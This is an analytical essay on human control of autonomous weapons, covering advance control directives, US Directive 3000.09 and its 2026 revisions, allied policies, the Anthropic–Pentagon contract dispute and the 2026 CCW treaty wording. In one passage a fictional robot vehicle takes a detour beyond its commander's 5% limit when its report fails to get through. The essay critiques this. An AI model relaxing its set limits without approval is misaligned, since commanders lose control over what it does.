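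Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack. It added that an autonomous weapon's own software could still abort it. That could be an advantage over an ordinary shell, but the software can respond only to what its designers prepared it to recognise, which might include a red cross on a roof but not a wedding party.

Very slow operations cause problems too. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes uncrewed vessels that travel through deep ocean at a few knots. A person watching one has almost nothing to decide for long periods and will probably stop paying attention. A commander who makes the important decisions before the voyage can make them while alert and with time to consult other people.

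Enemies can also jam the link that would carry an approval, which may be enough to disarm a weapon that needs permission for every strike. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that control is vulnerable if it relies on a continuous, high-bandwidth connection. The need to watch the machine and intervene at any moment also gives an enemy more ways to attack the system.

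The speed argument is stronger for defence than for attack. A ship's crew can't choose when a missile arrives, but an attacker can often wait until there is time to look. Armed forces want weapons that work alone because of jamming, but jamming doesn't make it lawful to attack something nobody has assessed. A commander can also set a weapon to fly away or destroy itself if it loses contact. The enemy could then defeat it with a jammer, but a force might reasonably accept that weakness to avoid a mistaken strike on a town.

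### What the commander can't know before launch

Norway agreed that a decision before launch could sometimes be enough, but not always. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, and Norway argued that this means reassessing an attack when circumstances change.

Pakistan objected to a draft sentence that seemed to make the decision before launch sufficient. A state could decide in good faith that a weapon would obey the law, then treat its duty as complete even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. Sri Lanka was more critical, calling "indirect" control a legal loophole that could reduce human control to programming before the mission.

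Singapore argued that the law judges people by the effects they could anticipate and doesn't demand perfect prediction. This standard works well for deciding blame, since a commander who took every reasonable precaution may not be at fault if a family arrives unexpectedly. But some changes are easy to anticipate in general terms. People move around a town all day, so a commander should expect the information to go out of date, even without knowing who will turn up or where.

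Proportionality is harder to judge, because before launch the commander may not know the likely civilian harm or the military advantage. The commander could instead consider the worst case. If the most harmful strike the limits allow would be acceptable even against the least valuable target, every strike within those limits should be proportionate. This is easy to establish where there are no civilians. In a town, though, the worst case might be destroying an empty army lorry beside a crowded shelter, which no commander could lawfully approve. The commander would then have to rely on most strikes being less harmful, but proportionate strikes can't make up for an excessive one.

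### A warship and a town

Suppose a warship in the open sea has a system that shoots down incoming missiles. The captain switches it on when an attack seems likely, and sets it to engage only fast objects flying towards the ship. The system defends a small area with few civilians in it, and each interception has the same military advantage, which is saving the ship and its crew. The captain can therefore weigh the likely effects before switching the system on. Asking someone to approve each interception would add little to that judgement and could delay the shot until it was too late.

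The system still has to identify its targets correctly. Before deployment, engineers can look for faults such as the overly broad criteria behind the Tornado shootdown. The captain's reasoning also depends on the ship's position. Near a busy airport, the crew would have to exclude the flight paths from the defended area or approve each shot themselves.

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition over a town. This weapon circles until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. It is programmed to attack any tank within two square kilometres during the next hour. Tanks, like missiles, are military by nature, so the weapon meets the ICRC's proposed limit on targets. But one tank may be beside a bread queue and the crew of another may be climbing out to surrender, and the commander has authorised both strikes without considering these circumstances.

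Tighter limits would help. The commander could have another drone check the streets, limit the search to five minutes and a single block, allow only one strike, and keep a link open to call off the attack. The commander would then be considering a particular tank in a particular street a few minutes before the attack, which is close to approving that attack individually. Over a town, therefore, advance limits may provide adequate control only when they are so tight that they work much like a good permission step.

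### Advance control directives

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposed making such decisions beforehand in a formal "advance control directive", which would set out what an autonomous system may do while people can't intervene. She modeled it on the advance care directive, a document in which patients state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide.

The document would describe the machine, the conditions it can work in and the missions it may carry out. It would cover the relevant law, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and safety procedures. It would also distinguish the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has authorised, and specify what records the machine must keep.

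To prepare it, the commander would work with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. The team could slow down a simulation of a cyber attack so that people could follow each decision, or speed up one of a long ocean patrol so that people stayed alert. Before signing, the commander would need to understand probabilities, know what makes the machine stop, and practise with it. The commander would also have to plan for situations where doing nothing could cause harm. Devitt asks, for example, whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat if doing so might reveal its position.

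Devitt argues that a commander who has received only part of the relevant information, or has acted under coercion, can't take moral responsibility for the result. A signature alone therefore wouldn't make the commander responsible, and the directive requires more than a general promise to accept blame.

Devitt also acknowledges strong evidence that medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and discussing every possibility beforehand is very hard. She suggests that planning for machines may be easier, because designers can restrict what machines do and don't have to allow for a machine changing its mind about the agreement. But this doesn't make the machines' surroundings any more predictable. A doctor or relative can also normally interpret a patient's directive when the time comes, but if a weapon has lost contact, nobody is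 there to notice that its directive no longer fits the situation.

The directive could still help investigators, because it would record what the commander had considered and tested, which a log of button presses can't do. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, it would help with tracing, because someone would have to understand the system and take responsibility for it. It would help less with tracking, because the weapon might still fail to respond to a reason that nobody had foreseen.

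### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They base this on mission command, a military approach in which commanders explain what they want to achieve and why, set the acceptable risk, and let subordinates decide how to do it. Devitt had used the same phrase for directives that would authorise specific, well-bounded actions. Under Hepworth and colleagues' proposal, a machine could work within the commander's broader intent, break the mission into parts and delegate some of them to other machines.

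The commander would have to express their intent in a form the machine could process. They would also need to set limits, decide when the machine must report back, and train with it enough to understand what it can do. Hepworth and colleagues say the human commander would remain accountable.

The paper illustrates the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out partway through the detour and approves it.

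In the story this was a sensible decision, because the soldier could have died if the vehicle had waited. But the vehicle relaxed a limit when nobody could stop it, and the commander approved the decision only afterwards. If an armed robot treated the edge of its target area in the same way, it might attack somewhere the commander had never assessed. Hepworth and colleagues compare the vehicle's choice to the initiative of a good human subordinate, but a human can understand why the limit exists and answer for breaking it.

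The proposal is partly a change of name, from "control" to "command". Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, and argue that this conflicts with autonomy. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already accepted that a controller could be distant from an attack in time and space. "Command" better describes how armies assign responsibility, but using that word doesn't give a commander any information about what has changed since launch. Hepworth and colleagues also make communication between commander and robot a central requirement, even though they argue against control partly because links fail. Some of that communication would happen before launch, but the vehicle in their story still needed to report a problem on the way.

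Of the two proposals, Devitt's gives the commander more control over a weapon, provided the machine has to stay within the directive when it loses contact.

### An empty field and a street with people

The same reasoning can help a disposal team decide what to authorise in advance. Suppose the team has fenced off a field, checked that nobody is inside and posted sentries. It could allow a robot to drive along set lanes all afternoon, photograph the ground and mark anything suspicious. If the organisation's rules permitted it, the team might also let the robot use explosive charges to destroy one familiar type of mine.

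The robot would have to leave every other kind of object alone and stay inside the fence. It would have to stop before the sentries went off duty and, after, say, five charges, wait for a technician to review its work. A sentry could also stop it if somebody entered the field. The team would need to keep people at a safe distance from the largest explosion the robot might cause. With those precautions, destroying a piece of scrap by mistake would waste only a charge and some time. Someone would still have to check the robot's search before declaring the field safe.

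In a street with people nearby, the team could authorise the robot in advance to drive to an agreed distance, film the object from several angles and back away, but shouldn't authorise it to lift the object or fire a disruptor at it. Someone might walk out of a shop, and nobody yet knows what the object is or what might set it off. The worst case is an explosion among people, and limiting the robot to one attempt or five minutes wouldn't make that acceptable.

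If the police emptied the buildings and closed the street, the team could let the robot go closer, since a mistake would be much less likely to hurt anyone. A technician would still need to choose how to deal with the object, because a plan for a familiar type of device can't cover one that nobody has identified.

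## What do governments and AI suppliers require of the human?

The main American and British policies on autonomous weapons both call for human involvement in the use of force, but neither requires a person to approve each attack. The American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, mines and unexploded ordnance, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary bomb-disposal robot. It can apply if the robot carries a machine gun, because it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions on armed platforms, including remotely operated ones.

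It also binds only the Defense Department, so it didn't apply to the Dallas police when they killed Johnson. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, and that the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control.

### Who selects the target

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The loitering munition that may attack any tank in a town would therefore be autonomous.

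A weapon with a permission step normally counts as semi-autonomous. Its software may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select each target or group. The definition of semi-autonomous doesn't specify how much thought that decision needs, so an operator who approves whatever the software proposes may still count as having selected the targets.

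The category can also depend on the crew's procedures. Some "fire and forget" missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when nobody is steering them. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets the operator chose. With careless procedures, the same missile could hit something nobody had selected.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating these definitions, at a time when people disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant. The term is hard to define partly because the software that picks out targets may not belong to any particular weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. An ordinary aircraft that bombs targets nominated by a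 separate program might then fall under stricter rules, even though the aircraft had not changed.

### The senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before the armed forces put it into operational use, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering.

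At the first review, the officials check that the design lets people exercise the required judgment, keeps each engagement within the time and area commanders intend, and takes account of risks to people and objects that aren't targets. By the second, they need a completed legal review and evidence from realistic tests, including tests of how an enemy might interfere. Engineers must also have shown they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment later change substantially, it needs a new review. A weapon approved for the open sea would probably need another review before the navy could use it in a busy port.

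Four groups of weapons don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, by engaging equipment in attacks that are very fast or very numerous
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by engaging equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as electronic attack

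"Supervised" here means that an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The warship that shoots down missiles would qualify if its crew could do this. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was added in 2023, and Kallenborn, an analyst quoted by Breaking Defense, thought it made a lethal robot dog easier to develop. The exemption is not limited to unoccupied equipment, so it could conceivably cover a robot that fires at a vehicle with soldiers inside.

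The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

These exemptions give manufacturers a reason to include a permission step, even though the directive doesn't require one. A weapon avoids the senior review if its only mode requires an operator to select every target. It still has to go through testing, ordinary procurement and a legal review, but the most senior officials don't have to examine whether the person approving targets can do the job. The exemption no longer applies if someone can switch the permission step off and let the weapon choose its own targets, so the Phantom might not qualify if Foundation built in the emergency exceptions its chief executive has discussed.

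### Judgment, but not a human in the loop

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although people often assume it does. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He called the revision "not a major policy change".

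The wording about judgment is the same as in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). CNAS (2023) thought changing it would have been very significant, because American diplomats had made the phrase central to their position at the United Nations. The Arms Control Association observed that neither version defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the language recognised the value of human judgment, but regretted that the department had missed an opportunity to clarify the wording.

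Because the term is undefined, the department can reasonably ask for different things from a missile-defence crew and a drone crew. This also makes the requirement easy to meet. A commander who sets a weapon's targets, area and duration has exercised some judgment, and if the three officials consider that enough, nobody has to approve the individual strikes.

One rule comes close to a permission step. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the limits its users intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Firlej and Taeihagh regard this as direct human control in a policy that otherwise focuses on design. If the radio link is down, the weapon can't get that input and must end the engagement. The fictional vehicle that took a 7% detour without waiting for an answer would have broken this rule if it had been a weapon pursuing a target.

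### The operator's screen and training

The directive is more specific about the operator's equipment. The interface must be easy for a trained operator to understand, for instance by showing which actions the operator must take and which the weapon will take. It must also report the weapon's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The technology and its data sources must be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain them.

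The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in the weapon's capabilities and lawful use. The training must also cover the weapon's limitations in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Such training might have helped the Patriot crews of 2003.

These rules address competence and some of the operator's need for information. They don't set a minimum time for a decision, specify what the operator must learn about civilians near the target, or require anyone to measure how often operators catch the machine's mistakes. Before approving a weapon for use, however, the senior officials must verify that its interface and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate judgment. They could insist on a test that uses known good and bad proposals to distinguish operator A from operator B, but they could also accept a much weaker demonstration.

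### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used here, the human's role would shift from a permission step, or direct command, towards a veto. The doctrine adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

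A Pentagon official responded that a human was "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI didn't select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts could be accurate, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter concerns the future. The directive would allow the department to change that practice.

President Trump then ordered a revision of the directive itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until early September, to update it and required annual reviews after that. Anyone who relies on the 2023 text therefore needs to check whether a later version has replaced it. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action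 as needed. A veto could meet that definition, and in some circumstances so could the power to switch off a weapon after a bad strike.

The US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill on 10 June with its own rules for autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill emphasised human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, while urging the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

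The committee's bill would also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law, so the department could no longer drop them just by rewriting the directive. The department would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't detail what human judgment would involve. Even with the committee's approval, the bill can't become law unless both chambers agree on the text.

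Meanwhile, the department has been preparing to field more of these weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to plan an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for that work.

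Hegseth had also told officials to approve counter-drone systems faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September under which lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. Reviewers may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Cutting duplicate work could save lives where drones are attacking soldiers. But if only a refusal needs a written explanation, a busy official has a reason to approve, as does an operator with a queue of vehicles waiting.

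### Who checks the Pentagon

Most of the directive's checks are internal, so they depend on the department having people to carry them out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten were weapons and others were tools for tasks such as processing surveillance.

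The auditors asked about six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February.

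Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The 2021 memo is also non-binding guidance. But the weapons directive requires any AI in a weapon to be consistent with the department's 2020 ethical principles, from which the six developed, and with its strategy for responsible AI. The directive also calls for monitoring changes in a weapon's surroundings, data and use after it enters service. The department may find that hard to do when its project officials don't know whether monitoring will happen.

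### Britain, NATO and France

The British Ministry of Defence uses the campaigners' phrase. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, quotes the ministry's position as "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement". JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 rulebook on AI, calls for "appropriate human oversight".

The term "context-appropriate" does not specify when the person must be involved. Under the ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, people can exercise control by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. Britain therefore accepts advance authorisation in suitable circumstances, which falls short of the control over each individual attack that Article 36 asked for in 2013.

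NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, are closer to the American wording. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, again without requiring approval of each strike.

In 2021 France's defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, recommended that the country give up lethal weapons that can change their own operating rules, including those on which targets to engage. It accepted weapons with some autonomous functions if they remained under human command. The recommendation rules out a class of weapon instead of asking for an unspecified amount of judgment, but the class is narrow. It probably doesn't include a shell that searches a chosen area for a fixed heat profile, because the shell can't change the profile.

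### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

The armed forces now buy AI models from commercial suppliers, some of which have tried to set their own conditions. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, clashed with the Defense Department, which wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

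Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted in February that fully autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence. He objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. The department replied that it had no interest in weapons that operated without human involvement, but that a private company should not dictate how the armed forces used a lawful tool.

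On autonomous weapons, the two sides' stated intentions were close, but they disagreed about who should have the power to hold the department to them. Anthropic had reason to want more than an assurance, because the directive permits autonomous weapons and the department can revise it. The department could reasonably worry about a supplier's terms governing an operation already under way, especially if the two later disagreed about what "fully autonomous" meant.

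On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case.

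OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. The agreement allowed the department to use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy required human control. That restriction may exclude very little, because the 2023 directive requires human judgment but not human control of each attack. As further safeguards, OpenAI said that the contract held the department to the rules in force when it was signed, and that the models would run only in the cloud, under OpenAI's safety systems, and not on the weapons themselves.

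The June memorandum strengthened the government's position against all suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Companies may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against these policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year.

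Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, described this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is less direct. It refers to a pattern of conduct and doesn't mention usage terms. A supplier that negotiated a restriction openly and could not switch the model off might argue that it had complied, but relying on that argument would be a considerable commercial risk.

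| Rule or condition | Who must decide | When | With what information | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive: semi-autonomous weapon | An operator, who selects the target or specific group | Before the engagement | The weapon's status, plus training in its limits | Ordinary procurement, testing and legal reviews |
| US directive: supervised defence against equipment | An operator, who can stop the weapon | While it operates | The same | The same reviews |
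| US directive: other autonomous weapons | The commander or operator who authorises its use | Possibly only before activation | The same | Three senior officials, twice, and lawyers |
| UK policy | People whose role depends on context | During use or when setting limits | Depends on context | Ministry of Defence |
| Anthropic's condition | A human with some part in selecting and engaging targets | Not fixed | Not fixed | Anthropic and the department, under a contract |
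| OpenAI's condition | Whoever law or department policy requires | When those rules require it | Whatever those rules require | The department, with some monitoring by OpenAI |

### What a supplier can verify

A supplier that runs its model in its own cloud may be able to see requests and refuse some of them, if the contract and secrecy rules allow it. But a request to identify the vehicles in a photograph may look the same whether the answer goes to an analyst writing a report or to software choosing a target. To tell these apart, the supplier would need to know how the answer is used, and its staff may have no access to that part of the system.

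The supplier can see even less if the armed forces put a copy of the model on a drone. A drone that works without a radio link can't report each use to the company, and the memorandum is meant to prevent the company from disabling it remotely. The company would have to rely on the department's records, if it was allowed to read them. Those records might show that an officer pressed "approve" but not whether the officer had looked at the picture.

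A supplier knows more about the model itself. Before delivery, the supplier can test how often the model misidentifies a vehicle, how its accuracy changes on unfamiliar terrain, and whether its confidence scores are reliable. It can give the results to the officials who review the weapon and the people who train its operators.

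## How has the wording changed in the treaty talks, and what was agreed?

A treaty could hold many states to the same standard of human control, whereas a government can rewrite its own weapons policy and a supplier's contract binds only those who sign it. But the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block wording that nearly all the others want. Since 2014, the main phrase in the talks has changed from "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement", and most of the changes in wording have left states freer to decide when and how a person takes part.

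### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The talks began as informal meetings of experts under a 2013 mandate, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The organisation Article 36 had proposed the term "meaningful human control" that year. Its paper *Evaluating human control* calls the term a "placeholder" for recognising that people must keep some capacity for control. In 2016, Article 36 suggested that states define the term using four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement and action; and accountability.

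Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) argued that better software could not replace a person, because people have "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation. It quoted the Holy See's statement to a CCW meeting that such judgement "cannot be put into algorithms". This argument supports a human decision on each attack, because it requires a person to consider the particular case.

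The parties left "meaningful human control" out of the eleven guiding principles they adopted in 2019. One principle keeps people responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Another concerns "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that its use complies with international law. This interaction could be an operator approving a target or an engineer testing the software years earlier, and the principles didn't require both. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) describes the expert group's next major conclusions, which had the same emphasis and required states to comply with the law throughout a weapon's life cycle.

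Later in 2023 the parties gave the GGE three years to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so that states could draft rules before deciding whether they would be binding. In 2024 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as states commented on it. The version of 12 May 2025 added the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

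In den Bosch asked delegates what they understood by the new term. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, his questions included whether it acknowledged that control could sometimes be indirect, for instance exercised before the weapon selected its target, and which factors should determine the amount and timing of control. Human Rights Watch welcomed the discussion but described the new term only as "related" to meaningful human control.

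"Meaningful" suggests a minimum that every weapon must meet, while "context-appropriate" lets the requirement vary. There is a good case for letting it vary, since a ship's missile defence and a munition over a town need different kinds of supervision. But "context-appropriate" didn't specify who would judge the context, or whether some contexts might require no human decision after launch.

In September 2025, delegates were still debating the phrase's meaning, and 42 states delivered a joint statement in favour of moving to negotiations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The version of 18 December 2025 kept the phrase provisionally, because nothing was final until delegates had agreed on everything. The Lieber Institute reports that delegates remained sharply divided in March 2026, and that several states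 wanted a binding requirement for context-appropriate judgement and control throughout a weapon's life.

### The argument over word order

In den Bosch's draft report of 7 July 2026, CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1, called for "human judgement and control" and made clear that this did not necessarily mean constant direct control. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the paragraph containing this wording. During the final session, which opened on 31 August, the chair instead proposed "control and human judgement", in which "human" describes only the judgement.

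Paragraph numbers also changed between versions, so a reference to "paragraph 36" is ambiguous unless the version is given. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the July draft, the chair's additional suggestions, a revised draft of 3 September (CRP.1/Rev.1) and the final report. In the July draft, paragraph 36 contained both the requirement for human judgement and control and the measures for meeting it. The chair's suggestions split this material across paragraphs 36 to 38, which became 35 to 37 in the revised draft because the chair had deleted an earlier paragraph. On the last evening, Türkiye cited one of the measures as 36(d), so the numbers seem to have changed again.

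The fullest public record of the argument is a set of unofficial United Nations (2026) transcripts made by speech-recognition software. They contain obvious mistakes. In one, the chair appears to describe a requirement of "controlling human judgment", when he almost certainly said "control and human judgment".

Israel supported the new order. It said that combining judgement and control in one concept could suggest ongoing human control over a weapon's operation, though it accepted that other readings were possible. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it, without supervising it throughout.

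Britain supported the change because it thought control included more than human action. Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human. Britain replied that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls an armed force might need to comply with the law. It said the critical point was to keep human judgement. For example, software that stops a munition from leaving a set area controls the weapon, but it can't judge whether an attack inside that area would be lawful.

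Pakistan answered that only people take such measures, which include setting the area, limiting the time and keeping the ability to switch the weapon off. It argued that if the text specified "human" for judgement but not for control, a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. Pakistan also thought judgement should come first, because people have to work out what the law requires before they can make a weapon comply. Japan agreed with that order but still supported the reversed phrase.

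Norway regarded even "human judgement and control" as a major concession. It wanted people to keep a central role in the use of force, interpret and apply the law themselves, and be able to impose their decisions on the weapon. But it was willing to accept the new word order if the surrounding paragraphs preserved those points.

States that wanted strong wording on human control did not always want strong limits on weapons. China said human control should be the core of the provision and supported a return to the earlier order. But it objected to listing an operation's scale, duration and geographical scope among the limits, and wanted to keep only the types of targets. Without limits on area and time, a commander could be responsible for "human control" over a weapon that searched a whole province for a week.

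The proposed text also allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh warned that this should not let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural", and Nigeria feared that human involvement could become nominal. Their concern also applies to direct control. Operator A directly controls each removal by a disposal robot, but the approval is procedural because Operator A approves 97% of the robot's proposals regardless of what they show.

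Another clause required people to determine, from an attack's anticipated effects, that it would comply with the law. Norway and Pakistan worried that a state might treat a determination before launch as sufficient. Israel instead worried that the clause might require a human determination for every use.

Delegates also disagreed about the measures for exercising control, such as limiting targets, area and duration. The ICRC wanted all of them to apply to every autonomous weapon, with the details varying from case to case. Israel saw them as examples of practical tools and wanted to add "where appropriate", while Canada did not regard them as obligations that must all be met. Norway praised the chair's introductory wording as "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording may help diplomats agree, but a commander couldn't tell from it whether a time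 limit was compulsory.

The chair's suggestions no longer included a limit on the number of engagements a weapon could carry out by itself. Denmark welcomed the deletion, but Nigeria and Norway wanted the limit back because it was concrete. Losing it may matter more than the order of the words "human", "judgement" and "control", because such a limit can work like a repeated permission step.

### What the September report kept and lost

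The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus. The official date is Friday 4 September, but the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair had asked delegates to "stop the clock" the previous evening. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text wasn't public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement.

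In den Bosch presented the report the following week to the committee preparing the Review Conference, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch had already published its own account, *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The table compares the GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 with In den Bosch's and Human Rights Watch's descriptions of the adopted report and, where noted, with the revised draft of 3 September.

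| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Law that the human role must uphold | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict (chair); only IHL (Human Rights Watch) |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference removed |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | References to design and development removed |
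| Weapons that can't comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring them | Paragraph deleted in the 3 September draft |
| Changes to a mission | The weapon can't significantly change its mission without human intervention | The 3 September draft referred to "material" changes |

Human Rights Watch approved of parts of the report, including the definition, the requirement for human control and judgement, and the restrictions on weapons that can't comply with the law. It blamed states including Russia and the United States for weakening the rest. Besides the losses in the table, it listed the removal of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

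Those four terms weren't in the December text. The July draft contained them, and the ICRC had wanted to keep them because they helped put into practice the ban on indiscriminate weapons. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the chair acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations didn't regard the terms as agreed concepts in IHL, so he clarified what they meant in this text rather than deleting them. That afternoon Peru still praised the provisions on reliability, predictability and traceability, while Chile complained that explainability no longer had equal standing. The references must therefore have been removed in the last day and a half.

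Norway had called the draft of 3 September a "razor-thin landing zone" and said that it would struggle to accept anything weaker, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that afternoon's meeting. It still joined the consensus. Austria later told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

Dropping predictability and reliability from the text is probably more serious than changing the word order. A commander can make a careful judgement before launch and still lose control if the weapon doesn't behave as expected. Article 36 put predictable, reliable and transparent technology first in its 2016 list for this reason. According to the chair, the final report still includes a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This partly replaces the dropped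 wording, but a weapon that people understand can still be unreliable.

The two accounts also differ on the law. "International law applicable in armed conflict" is broader than IHL. Two research institutes told delegates that the phrase would also cover arms-control treaties, and Norway understood it to include human rights law where it applies during a conflict. If the chair's description is exact, Human Rights Watch overstated how much the wording was narrowed. Both versions leave out ordinary policing, such as the Dallas operation.

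On 3 September, In den Bosch said he had deleted the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He suggested that negotiators could return to the subject if they later drafted an instrument. Austria, Brazil, Cuba, New Zealand and others regretted the deletion. Without such a rule, the text focuses on the use of a weapon, and a state may have spent years developing it by then.

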